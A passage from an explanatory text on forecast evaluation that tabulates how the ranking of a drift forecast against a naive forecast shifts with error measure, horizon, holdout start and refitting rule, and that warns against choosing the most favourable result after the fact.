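An evaluator can show how much a ranking depends on the design by tabulating results for every combination of measure, horizon, holdout start and refitting rule. The table below uses the ten-observation series, extended with two more values of 18. Each figure is drift's average error divided by the naive forecast's, so drift has the lower error where the figure is below 1. "Frozen" means the evaluator estimates the slope only at the first origin.

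| Measure and horizon | Holdout from observation 7, refitted | Holdout from observation 7, frozen | Holdout from observation 9, refitted | Holdout from observation 9, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAFE, h = 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| MAFE, h = 2 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| MAFE, h = 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| MSFE, h = 1 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.59 |
| MSFE, h = 2 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.47 | 2.60 |
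| MSFE, h = 3 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 3.40 | 3.40 |

Before calculating anything, the evaluator should name the cell that matches how people will use the forecasts. Suppose it is the top left one, where drift's error is 17% lower than the naive forecast's. The evaluator should then change one choice at a time. Any one of four changes removes drift's lead. Freezing the slope produces a tie, and starting the holdout later, forecasting two steps ahead or squaring the errors each puts the naive forecast ahead.

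Picking the most favourable cell afterwards is a search, like trying many start dates for the holdout, and needs the same kind of correction. Only one of the 24 cells favours drift, but the cells aren't independent evidence because they all come from the same six outcomes.

Epoch AI tested its rankings by leaving out one observation at a time and checking whether a different curve ranked first. Here, dropping observation 10 as a target lowers the top left value from 0.83 to 0.28 and the one-step MSFE below it from 1.33 to 0.12.

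The table should also show how many forecasts each column contains. The first two columns have six, five and four at the three horizons, and the last two have four, three and two. With many series, the evaluator should make one table for the total and another for the individual series, because in Islam and Mohammed's data that choice changed the baseline's result much more than doubling the horizon did.
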